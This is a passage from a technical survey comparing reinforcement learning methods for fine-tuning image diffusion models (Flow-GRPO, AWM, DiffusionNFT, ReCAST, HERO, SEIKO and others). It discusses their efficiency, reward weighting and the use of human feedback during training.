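Suppose the clean values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Halfway through a trajectory, at $s = 0.5$, the clean target has a variance of 2. In a 10-step trajectory, the next latent, at $u = 0.4$, adds 3.2 and raises the variance to 5.2.

The score depends only on the finished image. Once that image is known, the random draws that led to it contain no further information about the score, so training on them only adds noise. This argument is exact only if noised copies of an image have the same distribution as the latents on real trajectories that end in that image. A 10-step sampler and a generator partway through training meet this condition only approximately.

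The team tested the effect of noisier targets by pretraining small generators on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, two collections of tiny images. The noisier targets led to worse image quality after the same amount of training. The test used no reward, so it doesn't show how much the extra variance slows reward training.

### Speed and quality against Flow-GRPO

Xue and colleagues compared the GPU time that AWM and Flow-GRPO needed to reach similar scores.

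| Generator and reward | Flow-GRPO score | Hours | AWM score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.89 | 416 | 0.92 | 22 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.01 | 956 | 23.11 | 28 |
| FLUX, text | 0.95 | 344 | 0.95 | 40 |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08 | 339 | 23.08 | 50 |

AWM also reached Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95 sooner and ended at 0.985. The paper gives the speedup as 16.5 times in its results but 8 times in a figure caption. It reports a speedup of only 2.8 times for TempFlow-GRPO, which isolates the effect of single steps. The 2.8 matches the ratio of updates in *TempFlow-GRPO*, so it may not measure GPU time.

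Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT learned 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO on four tasks. It reached 0.98 on GenEval in about 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO took over 5,000 to reach 0.95. The team trained DiffusionNFT without classifier-free guidance, so it started from 0.24, whereas the original model scores 0.63 with guidance. Guidance needs two network passes per step, so leaving it out roughly halves the computation needed to generate images and accounts for part of the speedup.

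The team also trained one model on five rewards, including GenEval, text and PickScore. The table compares it with three Flow-GRPO models, each trained on a single reward. None of the four was trained on the aesthetic score or ImageReward.

| | GenEval | Text | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 5.32 | 1.06 |
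| Flow-GRPO on text | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 5.90 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 6.01 | 1.49 |

A single model therefore nearly matched or beat each specialist on the reward that specialist was trained on, though all the scores are automatic. Because the Flow-GRPO models each trained on only one reward, the table doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from DiffusionNFT and how much from combining rewards.

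### How much the likelihood estimate matters

DiffusionNFT and AWM differ from Flow-GRPO in several ways at once. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (February 2026) varied three of these separately in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*: the policy gradient loss, the sampler, and the method for estimating how likely the generator is to make an image. Flow-GRPO estimates this likelihood from the steps of the trajectory. The alternative, used by AWM, is to add fresh noise to the finished image and measure the prediction error.

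The choice of loss hardly mattered. With estimates from the finished image and a deterministic sampler, four different losses reached final GenEval scores between 0.94 and 0.96. GRPO's loss, which uses clipping and division by the standard deviation, scored lowest. Trajectory estimates reached similar final scores, 0.92 without guidance and 0.95 with it.

The methods differed much more in compute. Flow-GRPO needed 423 GPU-hours to reach 0.95, while the team's preferred method, which uses the finished image, averaged 90 over three runs. Choi and colleagues credit most of this gain to the likelihood estimate, but the sampler is a large part of it. The same kind of estimate was 4.68 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with a deterministic sampler, but only 1.24 times as fast with a noisy one. The noisy sampler took 40 steps to make usable images, and the deterministic one took 10. Flow-GRPO can train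 on rough 10-step images because it only compares them, but a method that trains on the image itself can teach the generator to reproduce the image's flaws. The main practical benefit of the finished-image estimate may be that it allows the use of a deterministic sampler, which needs fewer steps.

Training also used fewer scores, which would matter more if people supplied them. The team's GenEval runs used about 415,000 scores (360 rounds of 1,152 images), compared with 4.7 million over 4,100 rounds for Flow-GRPO. At the rates assumed earlier, 415,000 human judgements would still cost about $20,700 and take 576 hours.

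When Choi and colleagues ran AWM, it scored 0.89 on GenEval and 0.80 on text, well below the 0.985 and 0.96 reported in the AWM paper. AWM's results may therefore depend on details of the setup. Their study didn't include methods that divide credit among steps, so it doesn't show whether dividing credit would help further.

### Why reward weighting failed in 2023

Reward-weighted regression also added fresh noise to finished images, but it performed worse than DDPO in Black and colleagues' experiments. One important difference is that it never trained the model away from bad images. When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative half of DiffusionNFT's loss, which does this, the reward collapsed almost immediately.

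The earlier group of four images rated 1, 0, 0 and 1 suggests why. Reward weighting uses these ratings as weights, so the network imitates everything about A and D, including faults that all four images share, such as blur from a fast sampler. AWM's weights are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so A and D pull the network towards a shared fault as much as B and C push it away. These effects cancel, and the network learns only from the differences between good and bad images.

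The newer methods also collect fresh images in every round. This probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because reward-weighted regression performed worse than DDPO even with more frequent batches. The 2023 experiments used an older generator and different rewards, so they are not a controlled comparison with the newer methods.

Giving a bad image a negative weight makes the loss fall as the squared error grows. Because that error can grow without limit, the loss has no lowest point. *AdvantageFlow* (2026) reports that this makes training unstable, and adds a penalty for moving away from the version of the generator that made the images. DiffusionNFT's mirror image has a similar effect, because even for the worst image the loss has a lowest point at a finite distance from the old prediction.

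### Choosing weights for the noise levels

A program that adds fresh noise still has to decide how much weight to give each noise level in training. *Reward Score Matching* argues that many methods for training on rewards differ mainly in this choice and in how they estimate the value of a noisy latent.

Several teams found that emphasizing late steps is harmful. In DiffusionNFT, a weight of $1-s$ made training collapse, while weights that favoured early steps were more stable. A weight of $(1-s)/s$, which counts errors 81 times as much at $s = 0.1$ as at $s = 0.9$, makes the loss a true bound on the likelihood. But Xue et al. and Choi et al. both got better results with other weights, so a more faithful likelihood estimate is not necessarily a better training signal.

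In *Timestep Weighting* (September 2026), Ma, Shi and colleagues studied the choice and pointed out that developers often make it without noticing, when they decide what the network's error should measure. An error of 1 in the velocity becomes an error of $s$ in the predicted clean image and $1-s$ in the predicted noise. Measuring the squared error of the clean image is therefore the same as weighting the velocity loss by $s^2$, which gives 81 times as much weight to $s = 0.9$ as to $s = 0.1$.

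The team trained a small generator of CIFAR-10 images on six automatic rewards, with weights of the form

$$w(s) \propto s^{2(1-\alpha)}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ weights all levels equally, $\alpha = 0$ gives the clean-image weights, and negative values favour early steps even more. Negative values generally worked best for rewards for making images look like cars. Values near 0 worked best for a reward for matching the edges in reference images and for one for drawing the digit seven, which the generator had not seen in pretraining.

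The best weights also changed during training. On three of the six rewards, weighting early steps more heavily at first, then gradually shifting weight to later ones, gave a higher peak score than any fixed setting tested. For the digit, equal weights worked poorly when used from the start but became useful after the first phase. Ma and colleagues suggest that the best weights depend on how far the generator's current images are from images that score highly.

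The researchers also tested many settings in short runs and repeatedly dropped the worse half. This search usually found weights at least as good as the standard ones, using as much computation as two or three full runs. If people supplied the scores, it would also multiply the number of judgements needed. The main experiments used images only 32 pixels wide and a generator that takes no prompts, so the best settings may not transfer to large text-to-image models.

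### ReCAST: different weights for different rewards

ReCAST, also from September 2026, builds on DiffusionNFT. Chen and colleagues measured at which steps each reward becomes informative, and they use these measurements to change the mix of rewards from one noise level to the next. An image with legible text can therefore count as good at an early step, where legibility matters more, and as mediocre at a late one.

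To set the weights, the program divides each reward's gains by their average and takes the exponential. It then rescales the results until each reward has the total weight the user chose and every step has the same total. Suppose there are two steps and two rewards with equal total weights. The text reward has normalized gains of 1.6 at the early step and 0.4 at the late one, while the beauty reward has gains of 1 at both. Text then gets 65 percent of the weight at the early step and 35 percent at the late one. Beauty gets 35 and 65 percent, even though its gains are the same at both steps, because each step's total is fixed.

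Without this balancing, the combined weight would be far larger at some steps than at others. In one set of runs, ReCAST's combined training score averaged 0.099 higher than with constant weights. The measured gains alone accounted for 0.068 of the improvement and the balancing for the other 0.031.

When the training rewards included one for legible text, all four reward models not used in training also scored ReCAST higher, in 11 to 13 of 15 matched runs. The ImageReward score, for example, rose from 1.42 to 1.48. When GenEval replaced the text reward, the four models scored ReCAST higher in only 9 or 10 of the 15 runs, which could easily be chance.

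Ma and colleagues' results suggest that remeasuring the gains during training might help, at the cost of more scores.

### Backpropagating through a reward model

Another way to avoid dividing a score is to calculate how the score would change if each step changed slightly. This requires a differentiable reward model. The program follows the effect of each step through all the later ones to the finished image and its score:

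$$\nabla_\theta r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\, \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\, \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

Every step gets its own gradient from a single image, without the random trial and error of policy gradients. However, the gradient only describes small changes, so it may show how to sharpen a hand but not that a completely different layout would have scored higher.

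The middle factor is a product of derivatives, one for each later step. If each step magnifies a small change by a factor of 1.2, 40 steps magnify it about 1,500 times. If each step shrinks it to 0.8 of its size, almost nothing remains. The program also has to store the network's intermediate results at every step or recompute them. Zheng and colleagues describe backpropagation as highly effective but say that memory and exploding gradients restrict it in practice to steps with little noise.

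The main methods deal with these costs differently:

- **ReFL**, from the *ImageReward* paper, runs most of the trajectory normally, stops at a random late step, predicts the clean image and backpropagates through that one prediction.
- **DRaFT**, which Clark, Vicol and colleagues published in 2023, can backpropagate through the whole trajectory or only its last few steps.
- **AlignProp**, which Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues published the same year, also works through the trajectory but cuts it off at a random point. It saves memory by training a small set of added weights and recomputing intermediate results.

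Backpropagating only through late denoising steps saves memory but leaves out the early steps, which settle the layout. ReFL and truncated versions of DRaFT should therefore be better at improving texture and colour than at correcting the number of objects.

Backpropagation also makes it easier to exploit the reward model. Policy gradient training can reinforce a flaw only after a sampled image happens to exploit it, but the reward model's gradient directly gives the pixel changes that raise the score, including changes that people would not notice or would dislike. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) avoids reward gradients by extending the regression used in pretraining.

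These methods also can't use a human rating directly. A score of four out of five doesn't show how the score would change if a hand in the image were slightly different, so a developer first has to train a reward model on such ratings and then use its gradient. DiffusionNFT needs only a number for each image, so a person's rating could serve directly as $r$, with 1 for a good image and 0 for a bad one. However, Zheng and colleagues tested it only with automatic rewards.

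## Training with a person in the loop

A person could score the images while the generator trains with DDPO, GRPO or DiffusionNFT, but few teams have tried this because someone has to look at every batch. The most thorough attempt with an image generator is HERO, in which Hiranaka and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt at a time, using 512 to 1,152 human judgments.

### How HERO turns marks into rewards

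HERO repeats four steps:

1. The generator makes 64 or 128 images from the prompt. A person marks each one good or bad, then picks the best of the good ones. The program saves each image's latent and starting noise.
2. A small network learns to convert latents into lists of numbers, in such a way that good images lie close to the best one and bad images lie further away.
3. Each image's reward is the cosine similarity between its list and the best image's list. DDPO updates the generator with these rewards.
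4. The next batch starts from noise near that of the good images instead of from fresh random noise. About half of the batch starts near the best image's noise.

For a best image $b$, a good image $g$ and a bad image $d$, training in the second step reduces

$$\max\big(0,\ S(b, d) - S(b, g) + 0.5\big)$$

where $S$ is the cosine similarity. If the good image has a similarity of 0.9 to the best one and the bad image 0.6, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero once the gap between them is at least 0.5. (The paper prints the two similarities the other way round, which would pull bad images towards the best one, so this is presumably a misprint.)

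With a plain reward of 1 or 0, all good images count the same. The similarities also rank the images within each group, so a good image that resembles the favourite might get 0.95 and a borderline one 0.7. The network infers this ranking from resemblance to a single picture, not from the person's feedback, so it may undervalue a good image that looks different.

The team tested the reward design on a prompt for a narcissus flower reflected in a spring, checking 200 images from each version. The original model succeeded on 40 percent of them. Training with rewards of 1 and 0 raised this to 78 percent, and the full method reached 91 percent. Rewarding similarity to the average good image gave 82 percent with the small network and 76 percent without it. Picking a single best image therefore seems to have helped at least as much as the network, although the paper gives only one figure for each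 version.

To save time, HERO updates only about the last five denoising steps. On a 20-step task, this cut training time per round from 595 to 150 seconds. Those steps hardly affect layout, so much of the improvement in layout probably comes from reusing good starting noise. In a test that prompted for a black cat in a box, the success rate improved less when every batch started from ordinary random noise.

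### Results with about a thousand marks

For the prompt "1 hand", evaluators accepted a hand if it had exactly five fingers, one of them a thumb, in a physically possible pose. The original model produced such hands 11.9 percent of the time. HERO reached 34.2 percent after nine rounds of 128 marks, or 1,152 in total. D3PO reached 33.3 percent with about 5,000 judgements.

Marking an image took about half a second, and picking the best of 128 took about ten seconds, so one person could provide all the feedback for the hand task in roughly 11 minutes. But DreamBooth, a much simpler method that trains a generator on a few example pictures, achieved most of the same improvement, reaching 28 percent with the four images that evaluators liked best in the first batch.

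The other four tasks used 512 marks each. The table shows the percentage of images that met all the conditions of the task.

| | One blue rose in a vase | Black cat in a box | Narcissus by a spring | Mountains from a train window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.4 | 42.2 | 40.6 | 41.2 |
| Longer prompt written by GPT-4 | 47.9 | 36.5 | 27.6 | 93.8 |
| DreamBooth | 47.9 | 45.3 | 85.4 | 92.2 |
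| DDPO with PickScore | 71.0 | 55.5 | 61.5 | 37.5 |
| HERO | 80.7 | 75.0 | 91.2 | 99.5 |

HERO did best on every task, but a longer prompt was nearly enough for the train-window task. Training with PickScore made the results on that task worse. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people usually prefer a landscape without a window frame, so a reward model trained on general preferences favors images that don't match the request. A person giving feedback during training can reward images that include the frame.

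The evidence has several limits. Three people gave the feedback on these four tasks, and each also judged how well every method did in their own run. An evaluator who recognizes images from the model they trained may judge them more generously. D3PO's figure comes from its own paper, where other people decided which hands were normal. HERO uses the saved noise after training, so its success rates depend on both the new weights and the selected noise. The same weights might do less well with ordinary random noise.

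Each training run used a single prompt, though some of the effects carried over to others. One evaluator preferred green mountains and another preferred snow, and their models' images still reflected these preferences when the prompt was for a hiker on a hilltop. Training on one suggestive prompt raised the share of safe images on 14 related prompts from 57.5 to 87.0 percent. HERO still works only if the original model succeeds occasionally.

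### Steering a fixed model with minutes of labels

If a generator already makes good images most of the time, a developer may only need to suppress the bad ones. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, did this without changing the generator's weights. They trained a small reward model on a person's marks to estimate $r(x)$, the probability that image $x$ is acceptable. They then aimed to generate images with probability

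$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p(x)\, r(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the original probability. In most of their tasks, the program finds the predicted clean image at each denoising step, calculates which small changes would raise its score, and shifts the step in that direction. This is called guidance.

When bad images were rare, the team trained five reward models on the same bad examples, each with its own random selection of good ones. The program multiplies the five scores, so an image needs a high score from every model. Suppose each model gives good images 0.9 and bad ones 0.4. The products are about 0.59 and 0.01. If 23.7 percent of the original images are bad, exact sampling from the distribution reweighted by these products would reduce that share to about 0.5 percent, compared with 12 percent for a single model with the same scores.

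The table shows the share of bad images before and after the team applied its best version.

| What the team removed | Before | After | Time spent labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | 11.9% | 0.42% | Under 2 minutes |
| Watermarks on pictures of churches | 11.4% | 0.76% | About 3 minutes |
| Human faces in pictures of a fish, the tench | 68.6% | 1.0% | At most 3 minutes |
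| Visibly broken bedrooms | 12.6% | 1.36% | About 15 minutes |
| Stray text in Stable Diffusion's "A photo of a human" | 23.7% | 1.24% | At most 5 minutes |

The tench experiment also tested whether fresh feedback helps. The team collected ten good and ten bad examples in each of three rounds, using the latest reward model to steer the images in the second and third. This reduced the share of images with faces to 2.2 percent, before the team made other improvements to the guidance. Collecting the same number of examples from the original model all at once reduced it only to 6.8 percent. Because people supplied the labels, this is direct evidence that human feedback on current images can be more useful than feedback on images from the original model.

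These tasks are easier than most of those used to test HERO. Most involve a concrete fault, such as a watermark, and for the harder ones the reward model started from a network that already recognized objects. In four of the five tasks, more than three quarters of the original images were acceptable. The generator had nothing new to learn, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't add abilities or make good images better. Guidance also requires extra computation every time someone generates an image.

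The researchers labelled the images themselves, which matters less for spotting watermarks than it would for judging beauty. The few minutes of labelling produced only the labels used to train the reward model, and checking the results took thousands more.

### Choosing which images to show

HERO's evaluators see whatever the current generator makes. The same human effort achieves more if the program also searches for images whose scores it can't yet predict. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a method called SEIKO.

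In each round, SEIKO generates images, obtains scores for them and trains a reward model on all the scores collected so far. It also estimates how far off each of the model's predictions could be, and adds this uncertainty to the predicted score as a bonus. For example, if the model predicts 0.70 for one kind of image with an uncertainty of 0.05, and 0.60 for another with an uncertainty of 0.30, the totals are 0.75 and 0.90, so training moves the generator towards the second kind. If those images then get low scores, both the prediction and the bonus fall, and the generator moves away again.

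One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models on random resamples of the scores and use the highest prediction. Another is, roughly, to count the similar images that already have scores. In the simplest case, the bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ such images, so it falls to half its initial value after three images and a tenth after 99.

A bonus for unfamiliar images could lead the generator to produce noise. SEIKO prevents this with two KL penalties, one for moving away from the original model and one for moving away from the previous round's. If training reached the exact optimum, the new distribution would be

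$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x) + \hat g(x)}{\alpha+\beta}\right) p_{\text{previous}}(x)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\; p_{\text{original}}(x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted score, $\hat g$ is the bonus, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalties. An image that the original model could never make keeps a probability of zero.

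Uehara and colleagues measure a generator's quality as its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that the average quality of SEIKO's generators over all rounds falls short of any other generator's quality by at most twice the average uncertainty about the images SEIKO generates. Under common conditions, the gap shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it. The proof assumes that the bonus is at least as large as the reward model's errors and that each update finds the exact optimum, which is hard to ensure with large networks.

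All of SEIKO's experiments used simulated feedback. Trained predictors scored the proteins and molecules, and the LAION aesthetics predictor, instead of people, scored the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. With 15,360 scores in four rounds, the two versions of SEIKO reached aesthetic scores of 8.17 and 7.77. Training a reward model once, on images from the original generator, led to a score of 7.22. Collecting new scores without the bonus or the penalties led to only 6.24, so fresh feedback did not help by itself.

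A program that chooses comparisons by their uncertainty also has to distinguish uncertainty in the reward model from disagreement among people. Suppose there are two equally plausible reward models, and one gives image A a 90 percent chance of beating image B while the other gives it 10 percent. One person's choice is then strong evidence about which model is right, providing about 0.53 bits of information. If both models predict 50 percent because tastes are evenly split, the average prediction is the same, but the choice gives no information about which is right.

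*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for selecting the comparisons that should reveal most about a user's taste. The method needed fewer comparisons than random selection to adapt an image generator to particular styles.

The largest reported savings in labels are for language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both a reward model and a language model as new choices arrived, and used uncertainty to decide what to ask. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched the results of ordinary offline training with 200,000. They extrapolate to a thousandfold saving with a million labels. Nobody has shown savings this large for images.

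### Judgements of an older model

In HERO's hand task, the evaluator took about 74 seconds to judge a batch and the update took another 150 seconds, so the person and the computer had to take turns. A program could keep training while people judge, but they would then be judging images from an older version of the generator. *SAIL* (2026) describes the same problem with preference datasets collected before training.

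Importance ratios can correct for a small delay. Suppose the old version drew open hands 80 percent of the time and fists 20 percent, and people accept 30 percent of the open hands and 90 percent of the fists. The old version's approval rate is 42 percent. Since then, training has changed the mix to half and half, so the true rate is now 60 percent. To estimate this from the old judgements, the program multiplies each judgement of an open hand by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each judgement of a fist by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5:

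$$0.8 \times 0.625 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 0.9 = 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60$$

Reweighting old judgements to estimate a new model version's approval rate fails when the old and new versions differ too much. If the old version drew fists 2 percent of the time and the new one draws them 98 percent of the time, each judgement of a fist gets a weight of 49. Only about two of 100 old judgements concern fists, so a wrong click on one of them changes the estimated approval rate by 49 percentage points. If the old version never drew a hand holding a cup, there are no judgements of that pose to reweight.

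In a diffusion model, the exact ratio for a trajectory is the product of the ratios for all its steps, so small changes add up. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance that training has moved the average of step $t$, divided by the spread of that step's noise. If these shifts are the same for every trajectory, $n$ old judgements are worth about

$$n\, \exp\!\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t^2\right)$$

fresh ones. With 40 steps and a shift of 0.2 at each, 100 old judgements are worth about 20. With a shift of 0.4, they are worth less than one.

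DDPO uses a separate importance ratio for each denoising step, which avoids the instability of multiplying the ratios across all steps. This only partly corrects for the delay between generating an image and training on its feedback, because the older model also produced the rest of the trajectory. DDPO's tight clipping keeps the update stable but discards some of the old feedback, which wastes the work people did to provide it.

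Ratios also can't correct for a change in the person's standards. An image that got a good score in the first round may look mediocre to the same person by the eighth, and replaying old trajectories would reuse the outdated score. HERO trains its small network only on the current batch. SEIKO can use older scores because its reward model learns how good an image is, regardless of which version of the generator made it, but this too assumes that people's standards stay the same.

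### Live feedback since 2025

Little work published in 2025 or 2026 has people judge images while a generator's weights change. Hiranaka and colleagues presented HERO at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and no larger experiment of this kind has clearly replaced it. *PrefPaint* (2025) proposes using doctors' feedback to train a model that fills in missing parts of medical images of polyps. Expert judges make sense there because most people can't tell whether a generated polyp is realistic.

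Some companies now offer to make live feedback much faster. According to Rapidata's *Online RLHF*, the company's annotators can rank a group of 4 to 16 images in about three to eight seconds, with hundreds of groups in progress at once. Its *Replace the reward model with real humans* advertises more than 6,000 annotations per minute, with a time limit on each request so that training does not have to wait. At that rate, comparing every pair among eight images for each of 48 prompts would take about 13 seconds and, at five cents per comparison, cost $67 per training step. These are a vendor's claims about its own service, and the speed figures don't measure how carefully annotators look at the images.

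Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* also describes an experiment that trained the generator using human choices and, for comparison, GPT-4o's choices. Both judges received the same seven example pairs, and the human annotators had to do well on these before seeing real tasks. The experiment tested only one object, but it is one of the few direct comparisons of human and automatic judges during training.

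Researchers have done more with live feedback on a fixed generator. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) describe MultiBO, which helps a user get closer to a particular picture they have in mind. The user sees four images from SDXL, picks the closest and repeats this for 50 rounds. The program assumes that each image has a hidden score $f$ and that the chance of choosing image $w$ is

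$$P(w) = \frac{e^{f_w}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{f_j}}$$

This extends the Bradley-Terry model from two images to four. A person who picks one image prefers it to the other three, so each choice usually gives more information than a choice between two.

MultiBO adjusts a small set of numbers that bend and shift the network's internal features during the first fifth of the denoising steps. After each choice the user makes, it updates its estimate of how the user's score depends on these numbers and how uncertain that estimate is. It then finds the setting with the largest expected improvement. It generates the next four images from settings between that one and the best so far, with random variations in the directions that seem to matter most to the user.

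In the experiments, the user worked towards a visible target image so that the researchers could measure progress. The final images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.936 to their targets, compared with 0.925 when the same search used CLIP similarity in place of the person. Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that people notice things that CLIP similarity doesn't capture. That explanation is incomplete, because CLIP similarity was also the measure of success, so some of the difference may come from chance in the search. The team also had 30 outside volunteers judge which method's images came closest to the targets, and reports promising results.

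Fifty rounds of choices produce one picture, and the user has to start over for the next. Training the weights carries a preference over to later images, but Yan and Cheng (2026) point out in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* that this may be an older preference, or an average of many people's, instead of what the user wants now. Users often work out what they want only after seeing a few attempts, and a dataset collected in advance cannot record preferences formed this way.
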